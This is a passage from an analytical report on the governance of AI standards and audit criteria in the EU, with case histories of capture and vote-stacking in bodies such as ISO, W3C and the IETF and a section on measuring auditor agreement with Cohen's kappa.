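The total is about €4.2 million, but it covers all the organisations' work on standards, from toys to medical devices, and the Commission doesn't say how much goes to AI. ETUC's grant wouldn't cover two corporate delegates at $250,000 each, the figure in the earlier invented example. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, told the Observatory that gathering feedback and attending meetings is a full-time job. The Commission has also funded individual experts who need support, through the StandICT.eu programme, and has offered grants to recruit people from universities, small firms and societal organisations.

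The funding seems to have produced real participation, since three of the four organisations are active in JTC 21 and the fourth, ECOS, mostly monitors the work. But none of the four can vote on a standard, so a consumer expert who persuades a working group still depends on national delegations to keep the result.

ForHumanity has no comparable funding. Its US charity took in less over five years than ETUC receives from the EU in one. Public grants are one of the few remedies that directly address Olson's problem, because taxpayers cover the cost of attending. They also make recipients dependent on the Commission, which could be awkward for a consumer group that wanted to oppose a standard the Commission was impatient to approve.

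### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on policy.

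The complaint rested on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The Observatory argued that if these texts have the force of law, the public should know who writes them.

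The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, and the Commission replied in February 2026. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the 2024 ruling doesn't extend to minutes and working papers. It also argued that releasing those would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The membership list its officials can see names only the national body that appointed each expert.

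The Commission rejected the rules for its own expert groups as unsuitable for JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its technical knowledge. This is a reasonable objection to the conflict rule. But the Observatory had also asked for disclosure, and a committee can publish where its members work without excluding any of them. The Commission's only response on disclosure was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Their standards are sold to users, and it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce those sales.

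Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, also had remaining concerns. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified its oversight but wrote that important issues remained. She pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more openness from the standards bodies.

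Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. According to the official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had subjected their work to meaningful review and was trying to increase civil society's role. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

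The Ombudsman cleared the Commission but not JTC 21, because she examined how well the Commission supervised CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, and not whether a company had weakened a clause. Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, but a change in the law could require disclosure. Adach (2026) reported in October, in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, that the Commission had proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standards. The European Parliament and member states could use it to add that requirement.

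Outsiders can't find out who employs the drafters from JTC 21, which keeps its working papers private, or even from ForHumanity, which makes its comments public. Simcoe could at least measure commercial participation in the Internet Engineering Task Force from the email domains in its public archives.

### Late standards and shortcuts

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but by its February 2026 reply it had cited none for the AI Act. It said it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The law also lets it write its own "common specifications" to replace missing or inadequate standards. It had no plans to do so then, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

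Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately slowing JTC 21 down because they preferred to work at the international level. They offered no direct proof, and there are more innocent explanations for the delays. JTC 21 had to turn a broad law about fundamental rights into testable requirements. The academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell say no harmonised standard had done this before. An interim review by the Commission in February 2025 also found problems in the drafts that needed further work.

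CEN and CENELEC responded with exceptional measures. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 their Technical Board postponed proposals for new projects, even though it accepted that some met a market need. In October the two organisations also set up a small group of active experts and working group leaders to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to be published directly after a successful enquiry vote, without the separate formal vote.

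These shortcuts make it harder for a delegation to get its way by stalling, because there is one fewer vote in which to do it and a small group can settle in a week what a large one might discuss for months. But a company that wants to influence the text also has fewer people to persuade. Under the normal procedure, national bodies vote on the text again after the drafters have dealt with the comments from the enquiry. Without that vote, a consumer group whose objection the drafters dismiss has to hope that the Commission notices.

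Delaying the standards became more attractive in November 2025, when the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, they would apply once standards and other support were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

Before the proposal, providers had good reason to want the standards finished, because the law would apply with or without them. The proposal would tie the start of obligations to the standards, so each month without standards could delay those obligations by another month, until the final date. The war-of-attrition model leaves out this possibility that a provider could gain from having no text at all. A fixed starting date would give providers time to prepare without rewarding those who slow the drafting down.

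### A code with independent drafters

The EU tried a different method for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Act provided for a Code of Practice that developers could sign to help show that they comply before harmonised standards were ready. The Commission's AI Office ran the process and appointed independent chairs to write the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The Commission received 430 submissions at the outset, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part.

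This process was closer to open volunteer drafting than JTC 21's is, because people could take part without joining a national standards body, and they commented on successive drafts. It was also much faster. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the Commission published the final code in July 2025, while the standards it had requested in 2023 were still unfinished in early 2026. This is partly because the chairs could decide what to write after hearing the objections, whereas JTC 21 needs consensus among people with opposing interests. A company that disliked a draft could object or refuse to sign the final code, but it couldn't delay the text by withholding agreement.

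Companies therefore had to influence the chairs, and critics said companies had better access to them than anyone else. Developers of general-purpose models attended dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, while other stakeholders did not. *Bias baked in* predicted that the developers would do most of the work in these workshops. In a later report, covered by Euronews (2025) in June, two NGOs claimed that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and that this had weakened the rules for advanced AI. The NGOs also objected to the Commission's use of outside consultants, arguing that it should reject any consultancy with a commercial interest in the outcome. The Commission's own tender had ruled out contractors with conflicting interests.

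The workshops had a practical reason, which was that only the handful of companies building the largest models know whether a proposed test is feasible or how long it would take. But in a closed meeting, a company can exaggerate the difficulty of a test with nobody from a rival organisation or a university there to contradict it.

The other participants had to compete for the chairs' limited attention, as people do in internet standards work. If 1,000 of them each sent two pages on a draft, the chairs would have 2,000 pages to read in a few weeks. A developer that could explain its objection in person would have a large advantage even if the chairs were completely fair.

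Unequal access doesn't prove that the developers weakened the code. But that claim is easier to test here than at JTC 21, because the Commission published the successive drafts. Researchers can find each requirement that became looser and check whether the chairs gave a safety reason for the change. To trace a change to a company, they would also need to know what each developer asked for in its workshops.

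## Case histories of pressure on open and consensus processes

JTC 21's critics could describe tactics but couldn't connect them to a vote. Some older disputes, mostly over software and the internet, left better records of who joined, how they voted and what text resulted. None concerns AI audit criteria, so any lesson for ForHumanity or JTC 21 is an inference.

### Office Open XML and the late joiners

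Microsoft developed the file format Office Open XML for its office software. In December 2006 the industry association Ecma International submitted the format to ISO and its sister body IEC through a "fast track", in which national standards bodies vote on a finished text instead of drafting one together. A rival format, OpenDocument, already had ISO's approval, and some governments were beginning to favour open standards when they bought software.

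Approval required passing two tests (ISO, 2008). At least two-thirds of the votes from "participating" countries, those with full membership of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, had to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of the votes from all countries could be against. Neither test counted abstentions. An observing country could gain influence by upgrading to participating membership, because its vote would then count in both tests. The format failed both tests in September 2007, according to the ISO announcement reproduced in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), and passed both in March 2008.

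| | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating countries in favour | At least 66.7% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All countries against | At most 25% | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

Eleven countries had upgraded to participating status shortly before the first ballot closed. Updegrove (2007), in *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML*, reported that nine of them voted in favour, one voted against and one abstained. Of the other 30 participating countries, eight voted in favour, 14 voted against and eight abstained, so without the newcomers support would have been 36%, excluding abstentions. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer whose firm represents the consortium behind OpenDocument, suspected that Microsoft had urged the countries to upgrade but acknowledged that he was inferring this from how they voted. In a press release, Microsoft called the result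 encouraging because 51 countries had supported the format.

The best-documented recruiting took place inside national bodies. At the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS), any organisation could join the working group for 17,000 kronor, or about $2,500, according to the blog post *Hijacked OOXML vote*. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) put the number of late arrivals at 23, some of whom had joined only the day before the vote on OOXML. SIS's chief executive later said that there were 25 to 27 and that most favoured the format (quoted in Webster, *Sweden*, 2008). Paying for all 23 would have cost a single company about $57,500.

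The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that Microsoft had offered "market assistance" to companies that pledged to vote its way. According to Microsoft's *Open XML*, one employee emailed two partners, asking them to join at their own expense and mentioning marketing activities and extra support. The employee withdrew the message within hours, and Microsoft's Swedish managers reported it to SIS. Microsoft also pointed out that the rules allowed late joining, that IBM had been recruiting opponents from among the same companies and that Google had also joined late. BetaNews noted that another Microsoft manager had described an offer of money, which the company also retracted.

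SIS annulled the vote because it had evidence that one participant had voted more than once, and it told reporters that this was its only reason, according to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007). There was no time for a second vote, so Sweden abstained. The annulment didn't change the international result, because the format would have failed both tests even if Sweden had voted yes.

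SIS's next rules required an organisation to belong to a committee for three weeks before it could vote. In wictorwilen.se's *Aftermath of Swedish OOXML vote*, a supporter of the format welcomed the change but predicted that committee stuffing would just start three weeks earlier. A longer wait would make stuffing harder, especially if members also had to do some work, but neither measure would stop a company that plans its campaign a year ahead.

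A supermajority rule provided some protection in the United States. V1, the technical committee that advised on the American vote, grew from seven voting members at the start of 2007 to 26 by July. Updegrove's *How the Game is Played* (2007) quotes figures from Rob Weir of IBM, a leading opponent of the format, showing that 16 members joined in the final month and 14 of those voted to approve with comments. Microsoft's *US technical committee reaches deadlock* reports the result as 15 to 10 with one abstention. On these figures, Microsoft and those 14 newcomers cast every vote in favour, but their 60% fell short of the two-thirds the committee needed.

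Microsoft explained the growth of V1 differently, pointing out that as late as May only two members had experience building software for the format, while many of the newcomers did. That is a fair point, because a committee without them would have known less about the text it was judging, but it doesn't explain why they joined just as the voting started.

After V1 deadlocked, the decision went to an executive board, which approved the format with comments by 12 votes to three, according to BetaNews' *US INCITS Votes to Approve OOXML With Comments* (2007). Supporters included Apple and the Department of Homeland Security, and opponents included IBM and Oracle. The rule had prevented a stacked committee from deciding the country's position, but it didn't ensure that the board would share the older members' doubts.

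### From failure to approval

The first ballot produced 3,500 comments, which ISO reduced to just over 1,000 separate issues. Delegates had five days in Geneva in February 2008 to deal with them. They discussed the issues that countries considered most important, such as accessibility and date formats, and voted on the rest without discussion. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. ABC News' *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML* reported that Denmark and the Czech Republic moved from no to yes and Finland from abstention to yes, while Cuba moved from yes to no and Kenya from yes to abstention.

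The late upgrades may not have decided the final result. If the eleven countries voted in March as they had in September, the other participating countries favoured the format by 15 to seven, or 68%, just enough for approval. The changes to the text, or lobbying in countries that had been members for years, could have mattered more.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but none of the appeals got the two-thirds support it needed on the ISO and IEC management boards, according to the official statement reproduced in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). Representatives from six countries then complained, in a declaration quoted in *The CONSEGI 2008 Declaration*, about "the bending of the rules" and the boards' failure to examine the substance of the appeals. ISO's leadership maintained that the process had followed the rules. Both claims could be true of the Geneva meeting,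 since the delegates themselves had agreed to vote on issues they hadn't discussed.

The dispute also damaged unrelated work. The subcommittee for document formats had gained many new members, and a ballot counted only if half of its participating countries voted. *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* reports that no ballot met that threshold in the weeks after September 2007. Updegrove, in *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due*, blamed the eleven countries that had upgraded their membership late, because at least eight of them hadn't voted in a later ballot. Rick Jelliffe, an expert on document formats who took part, replied in the comments that the problem had started earlier. By his count, 11 of the 21 countries that joined in the preceding year or so had never voted on another draft, and those 11 had split evenly over Microsoft's format.

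A drafting body could suffer the same harm without being captured. If people join to fight over one clause and then stop reading drafts, a rule that requires half the members to respond will block corrections to every other clause.

The case is good evidence of stacking but weaker evidence of capture. A file format standard is meant to let different programs read the same documents, and nobody has shown that the newcomers made the text worse for that purpose. Many of them voted for a text that the comments then improved. But with audit criteria, the same tactic could bring in people to vote for the loose hiring rule, and no later product test would expose the result.

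### Would a rule on balance have stopped it?

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the bodies that write American national standards, tries to prevent stacking with a rule on balance. Each voting member of a drafting committee belongs to an interest category, typically producer, user or general interest. No category should hold a majority or, for safety standards, more than a third of the seats. A separate rule bars any single interest, person or organisation from dominating the process, but ANSI does not require a test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

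ANSI's rule wouldn't have helped in Sweden, which it doesn't cover, or in the ISO ballot, where each country has one vote whatever its interests. Such a rule might have protected a committee like V1 if Microsoft and the 14 newcomers who voted with it had all counted as one interest. Together they held 15 of the 26 seats, or 58%, which would have exceeded the limit of half.

The 15 supporters probably wouldn't have counted as a single interest group, because categories describe what an organisation does and not whose business it depends on. A reader's list of V1's new members, posted under Updegrove's article, includes makers of backup and mind-mapping software, a direct marketing firm, BP, and the Washington State Archives. If the 15 had been six producers, five users and four general members, the committee could have looked well balanced. JTC 21's consultants would be just as hard to classify.

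*Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) found that criteria such as balance have no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply them in different ways. For a balance requirement to be useful for AI audits, the drafting body would have to ask members who pays them and who their largest customers are, and apply the requirement at every stage where people vote.

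*Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988, concerned companies that packed a vote on a safety standard. A panel of the National Fire Protection Association had approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel conduit then recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their expenses and sent them to its 1980 annual meeting to vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the association's rules, but the court held that Allied Tube could still be liable under antitrust law. A balanced panel wouldn't have changed the result, because the recruits voted at a later stage, the annual meeting. Of these cases, this one is the closest to an audit criterion, because building inspectors use the electrical code to decide what passes.

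### Do Not Track and the option of having no standard

A company that wants a standard has reason to stack a vote, but the advertising companies in the World Wide Web Consortium's Do Not Track group didn't need a standard. The consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, set up the group in September 2011. The group had to define a signal that a browser would send to every website to show that the user didn't want to be tracked, and what a website should do on receiving it.

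W3C groups seek consensus. If they can't reach it, the chairs can decide, and dissenters can file formal objections. In the group standardizing the Do Not Track signal, browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates argued for years about what counted as tracking and which data companies could still collect. The dispute got worse in 2012, when Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a signal users hadn't chosen didn't express their preference. Privacy advocates thought the default was reasonable because most people would choose not to be tracked.

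In July 2013 the chairs rejected the advertising industry's proposal for the main text. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the best-known privacy advocates in the group, resigned that month because he saw no prospect of agreement. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body, left in September, saying the process had failed and it would work on its own programme instead.

The group went on to produce fairly complete drafts, so the chairs had largely solved the deadlock. W3C still closed the group in January 2019 without adopting a standard, explaining that too few companies had deployed the signal or planned to support it.

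Farrell and Simcoe assume that participants prefer any standard to none. The advertisers probably didn't, because they could keep tracking people as long as there was no standard. This doesn't mean they stalled on purpose, since the disagreement over defaults was genuine and the advocates also refused compromises. But the advertisers could let the talks fail without losing much, and a neutral chair with the power to choose a text couldn't make them use it.

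California later adopted privacy rules that require businesses to treat a similar browser signal as a legal request not to sell the user's data. W3C couldn't impose such a requirement for Do Not Track, and a voluntary audit scheme could face the same difficulty.

### Outvoting the objectors on copy protection

W3C also had to decide whether to standardise Encrypted Media Extensions, which let a web page play copy-protected video through a decryption component in the browser. Netflix, Google and Microsoft helped develop the extensions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had joined W3C to oppose the work.

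EFF's practical objection was that American copyright law can make it illegal to break copy protection even for a lawful purpose. A researcher who found a security flaw in the decryption component could be sued for studying it. EFF proposed that W3C members promise to sue only if someone had also broken another law, such as by pirating a film. Supporters of the standard replied that copy-protected video already existed, mostly through plug-ins with worse security and privacy, and that viewers would move to closed apps without a web standard.

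W3C didn't require the promise. Tim Berners-Lee, its director, overruled the objections in July 2017, and EFF gathered enough support from other members to force a vote on appeal. Member organisations, which pay annual fees, had one vote each. Of the 185 that voted, 108 supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C published the standard in September, and EFF resigned the same day.

Excluding abstentions, the 58% in favour at W3C rises to 65%, just short of the two-thirds of votes for or against that V1 required. Under rough consensus, the result would have depended on whether the group had properly answered the objection about security research, whatever the percentage in favour. EFF said it hadn't. W3C's leaders had considered the proposed legal promise at length, but they thought it wrong to hold up the technical work over a promise that many members wouldn't make.

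Companies had joined W3C over many years because they build things for the web, while people who might one day want to study a decryption component had little reason to pay a membership fee. The membership therefore favoured companies without anyone needing to stack the vote. A drafting body that gives votes to those who pay for licences can end up with the same imbalance, even if everyone votes honestly.

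### The IETF's refusal to design for wiretapping

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which works by rough consensus, has twice resisted pressure to make communications easier to monitor. The first dispute began in 1999, as telephone calls were moving onto the internet. American law required telephone companies to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps, and some engineers asked whether IETF protocols should include wiretapping features. The IETF's leadership opened a public mailing list and debated the question at a full meeting.

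RFC 2804, published in May 2000, announced that the IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing its standards. It gave mainly engineering reasons. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, while the IETF writes standards for all of them. Any feature for secret access also makes a system more complex and gives attackers something to exploit. The document explicitly took no moral position on wiretapping.

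People on the other side argued that manufacturers would have to build the features anyway, and that it would be safer to design them in public. The IETF accepted part of this argument. RFC 2804 encouraged companies to publish their methods so that others could look for flaws, and in 2004 Cisco described its wiretapping design in an RFC that wasn't a standard. The refusal kept wiretapping requirements out of the IETF's standards, but companies still developed the technology.

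### TLS 1.3 as a case of forum shopping

The second dispute concerned TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Older versions let a server use one long-lived key to set up many connections. A bank could give a copy of that key to its monitoring equipment, record the traffic inside its data centre and decrypt it later to investigate fraud or faults. Anyone who stole the key could do the same. TLS 1.3 removed this option and required fresh keys for each connection, so that a stolen server key couldn't be used to decrypt old recordings.

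Representatives of American financial firms asked the TLS working group in 2016 to keep the older method. They said they had legal duties to monitor their networks and that replacing their equipment would be slow and expensive. Many participants answered that the firms had arrived late, that there were other ways to monitor a data centre, and that nobody could confine a weaker method to data centres once it was in the standard.

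Supporters then drafted two proposals to allow monitoring as an addition to TLS 1.3. The working group discussed them at meetings in 2017 and 2018 but didn't reach consensus to adopt either. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 without a monitoring option.

About three months later, ETSI, a European standards body that had worked on lawful interception for telephone networks, published a variant called Enterprise TLS, or eTLS. It let a server reuse a key and share it with monitoring equipment. The IETF objected that the name made the variant sound like a version of the IETF's own protocol, and in 2019 ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security.

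The sequence follows Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping quite closely. The sponsors took a proposal to the most respected certifier in the field, failed to persuade it and found another that would approve the text. The argument over the name also fits the model, because the sponsors lost some of the IETF's credibility along with the letters "TLS".

The model fits the users less well. In the model, users reject a lenient certifier's approvals, but here the firms that wanted the variant would also be the ones running it. They needed a published specification for their suppliers more than they needed to persuade anyone. A customer's browser can connect to a server that uses the variant just as it would to one that uses ordinary TLS 1.3, unless the browser checks for reused keys.

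Supporters of the ETSI text would dispute the term "forum shopping". In their view, ETSI openly addressed a legitimate, unmet need with a document that anyone could read. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the variant, but a less convincing defence of its original name, which made it easy to assume that the two protocols gave the same protection.

If a volunteer body refused to weaken a clause, a developer might likewise take the looser version to another organisation and get a certificate with a similar name. ForHumanity's licence can't stop a rival from writing a looser scheme in different words. A regulator that accepts audit certificates could help by listing the exact criteria that qualify.

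### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL, a free program that many websites used to run TLS, was weakened by accident, without pressure from any company. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a programming error that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The error had been in released versions for more than two years. A contributor had introduced it, and the experienced developer who reviewed the change hadn't noticed it.

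Steve Marquess, who managed the OpenSSL foundation's money, wrote that month that the foundation normally received about $2,000 a year in donations. It paid most of its costs by selling consulting and support. Only one developer worked on the software full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. Some of the world's richest companies depended on the code and, with a few exceptions, contributed very little. After the disclosure made news around the world, about $9,000 arrived in a week, mostly in small gifts.

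Larger amounts followed within weeks, when the Linux Foundation announced a fund for neglected software. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, and the project recruited more people and adopted stricter rules for reviewing changes.

This is a clear case of free-riding, though it is harder to show that lack of money caused Heartbleed. Well-funded software has serious errors too, and a second paid reviewer might have missed this one. Underfunding does explain why so few people were looking. The "many eyes" argument was only partly right. A Google engineer and a Finnish security company found the error independently, but it took two years.

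ForHumanity also has little money, and it is less likely to receive a sudden influx of funding. Companies gave money after Heartbleed because their own servers were at risk, whereas a lenient audit rule mostly harms other people.

### How a newcomer gained control of XZ Utils

XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools found on most Linux systems, also had too few maintainers. For years Lasse Collin did the work almost alone and without pay. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements.

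During 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over some of the work. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that this was an "unpaid hobby project". Tan was by then the obvious person to help, and over the next year or so Collin gave Tan permission to change the code directly and then to publish new versions.

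In February 2024 Tan published a version containing a hidden back door. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it a month later while investigating why logins on a test machine were about half a second slower than usual. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions before most users had installed them.

Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. Many security researchers suspect a government because the operation took more than two years. They also believe the complaining accounts were part of it. No formal rule prevented an exhausted maintainer from giving responsibility to the most helpful person available, and healthy volunteer projects find successors the same way.

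Tan would easily have met ForHumanity's test of "extraordinary commitment" for becoming a Fellow. A newcomer's record of good work isn't enough protection if it earns them the power to approve changes alone. Requiring a second person to approve every change would help, but a project with only one active maintainer can't do this.

### Why famous cases mislead

Formal rule-breaking played a small part in these cases. SIS found a double vote, but the recruiting in Sweden was legal, W3C's members voted as their rules allowed, and Collin was free to choose a successor. A body that looks only for breaches would miss most of the pressure. A body that wants to detect it would also have to look beyond the drafting committee, because the Office Open XML dispute moved from V1 to a higher board, the steel companies went to an annual meeting, and the supporters of monitoring went to ETSI.

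Rough consensus appears to have worked well here, since the IETF twice kept a contested feature out of its standards. But both disputes concerned security, where the IETF had many experts and a strong shared belief in encryption. The same rule might not protect a small group whose only experts on a clause work for the companies that the clause affects.

These cases don't show how often such pressure succeeds, because people remember them for going wrong or for being unusually bitter. Likewise, the Office Open XML scandal doesn't show that ISO's process usually fails. In its announcement about that standard, ISO mentioned a portfolio of more than 17,000 standards, most of which never made the news. OpenDocument went through the same joint committee with no votes against it.

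One scandal in 17,000 also doesn't show that the process is safe, because capture that goes unnoticed leaves no case history. The cases that become famous tend to have a powerful loser with a reason to complain. IBM had the money and the motive to count V1's new members, but job applicants have no comparable party to do this for them.

Openness also affects which disputes appear in the case histories. The IETF and W3C keep public archives, so their disputes are easy to reconstruct, while a committee that hides its members' employers may appear to have fewer disputes than it does. A fairer test would take a random sample of ballots from several standards bodies, count the members who joined in the month before each vote, and check whether they voted differently from everyone else.

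## Tests of the criteria: official reviews and field compliance

Volunteers can write a bad rule even when no one pressures them, so finding bad rules requires checking the text itself. Regulators and researchers have started to do this for AI audit criteria. Regulators mostly review the criteria before anyone uses them, while researchers have studied what happened after New York City required audits of hiring software.

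### How to measure drift

The most direct way to check for quality drift is to compare two versions of the same criteria and look for weakened duties. Comparing only the totals can be misleading. Suppose version 1 has 100 criteria, 80 of them mandatory, and version 2 has 120, 84 of them mandatory. Version 2 looks stricter, but the drafters may have downgraded ten of the original duties to recommendations and added 14 new duties about record-keeping. Tracing each of the original 80 duties into version 2 would show that one in eight had become optional. Someone would still have to judge whether each downgrade had a good reason.

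Researchers could also trace each criterion to its legal source. This would identify legal duties that no criterion covers and criteria with no basis in the law, which may be padding or good practice. Tracing isn't enough by itself, because a text copied from the statute would get a perfect score but be of little use to an auditor. In *How do we develop a certification scheme?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that criteria must accurately reflect the law but must also set a standard for best practice instead of merely restating the law.

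The law can also change while the criteria stay the same. After Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, the ICO put the certification schemes it had approved under review. The schemes remain valid during the review.

Whether the criteria have kept up with technology is harder to measure. One method would be to keep a collection of test systems, add new types every year and count how many the criteria still cover. This would be a better measure than the date of the last revision, since a rule about keeping records may stay sound for twenty years.

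### Two auditors, the same evidence

Two auditors can test whether the criteria are clear by judging the same evidence separately. In this invented example, they apply 100 pass-or-fail criteria to one company.

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First auditor fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The auditors agree on 85 of the 100 criteria. That sounds good, but two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by luck. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass about 76.6% of the criteria (0.88 × 0.87) and both would fail about 1.6% (0.12 × 0.13), so they would agree on 78% anyway. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

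κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31

The unrounded figure for chance agreement is 0.7812. A kappa of 0 means the auditors agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed on everything. Every criterion in the example is binary, but binary wording does not ensure consistent verdicts because auditors still have to decide how much evidence is enough. The company would notice the problem when it tried to fix its failures, because one auditor would list 12 failures and the other 13, with only five in common.

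Kappa depends on how many criteria the company passes. If each auditor had passed about half of them, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70. A fall in kappa between two versions could therefore mean that the wording had become vaguer or just that the second company was better run. To measure drift, researchers would have to test both versions on the same evidence files, including enough from faulty systems.

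Small disagreements between auditors matter more when a certificate depends on meeting every criterion. ForHumanity's *UK GDPR*, which describes its certification scheme for UK data protection law, requires a data controller to comply with all the criteria. Suppose two auditors assess a fully compliant company against 100 criteria, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing it on any criterion. They would agree on 98% of the criteria on average, but each would pass the company on all 100 only 37% of the time, and they would disagree about the certificate 46% of the time. A real company could challenge mistakes before the final decision, which should make wrongful failures less common.

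None of the reviews and field studies described below had two auditors examine the same AI system, so they can't replace these invented figures with real ones. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns, however, that audit quality may be inconsistent because auditors have to work out for themselves how to do an audit. In the UK, if several bodies are going to certify companies under a data protection scheme, the national accreditation body, UKAS, may run a pilot to check that they get consistent results. Publishing each body's verdicts from such a pilot would let anyone calculate kappa.

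### The Commission's review of the draft AI standards

In February 2025 the European Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the EU AI Act. About a dozen officials from its AI Office and its research centre took part, using a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC, the bodies whose drafts they were judging.

The checklist covers whether a standard is consistent with the law and whether its wording allows arbitrary choices. Tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

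The loose hiring criterion from earlier, which only required an employer to test for bias and keep a record, would do badly on that last point because it doesn't specify how the software should perform. The strict criterion, with its 80% threshold, would do better. But the checklist also prohibits interpreting legal requirements, and an official might object that a fixed threshold does that, so drafters have to add detail to the law without appearing to decide what it means.

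The Commission reported three main kinds of problem but gave no examples, so the illustrations here are invented:

- **Granularity**, or how detailed the technical requirements are. "Use representative data" is too general to audit, while a rule naming one statistical test may not suit every system.
- **Interplay** between the standards. The one on risk management might let a vendor decide how much bias is acceptable while another sets a fixed limit.
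- **Structure and scope.** A standard might cover hiring software when the vendor sells it but not after a customer retrains it.

These findings are good evidence that the drafts weren't ready, but they don't show why. A vague requirement could result from company pressure, an honest compromise or a lack of time. One review can't show drift either, but the Commission plans to use the same checklist for the finished standards. Publishing both sets of findings would show which problems the drafters had fixed and whether new ones had appeared.

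### Why ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit

The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that some large companies wanted Europe to adopt, didn't meet the Act's quality management requirement. Its two reasons were "foundational differences" between the texts in the meaning of risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

The difference in what "risk" means can change a decision. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 10% chance that its hiring tool has a fault that would wrongly reject 2,000 applicants. If the fault came to light, the vendor would lose $500,000 in sales and legal costs, so the expected loss is $50,000. Finding and fixing the fault would cost $200,000. If "risk" means risk to the organisation, leaving the tool alone is the sensible choice. The calculation includes the 2,000 applicants only as possible litigants. A management system built for the Act has to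 count the harm to them directly.

A conscientious company could count harm to applicants among its own risks, but the Act doesn't leave that to the company. The difference in aims matters because an organisation can manage its AI work well in general and still sell a product that breaks the law.

The problem came from trying to use ISO/IEC 42001 for something other than its original purpose. The ruling doesn't mean the standard is bad for the purpose it was written for, and this isn't a case of drift, since nobody had changed the text. Volunteer criteria could run into the same problem if a government adopted a set written as voluntary good practice.

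### ForHumanity's applications to regulators

ForHumanity's volunteers have also sent their work to regulators, but submission, review and approval are separate steps. In Britain, a scheme's owner sends the ICO a proposal showing what the scheme covers and that there is demand for it. If the ICO accepts the proposal, the owner submits draft criteria, which the ICO assesses and asks the owner to change. UKAS then does its own assessment, and the owner must have tested the scheme before it begins. The ICO publishes the details of approved criteria.

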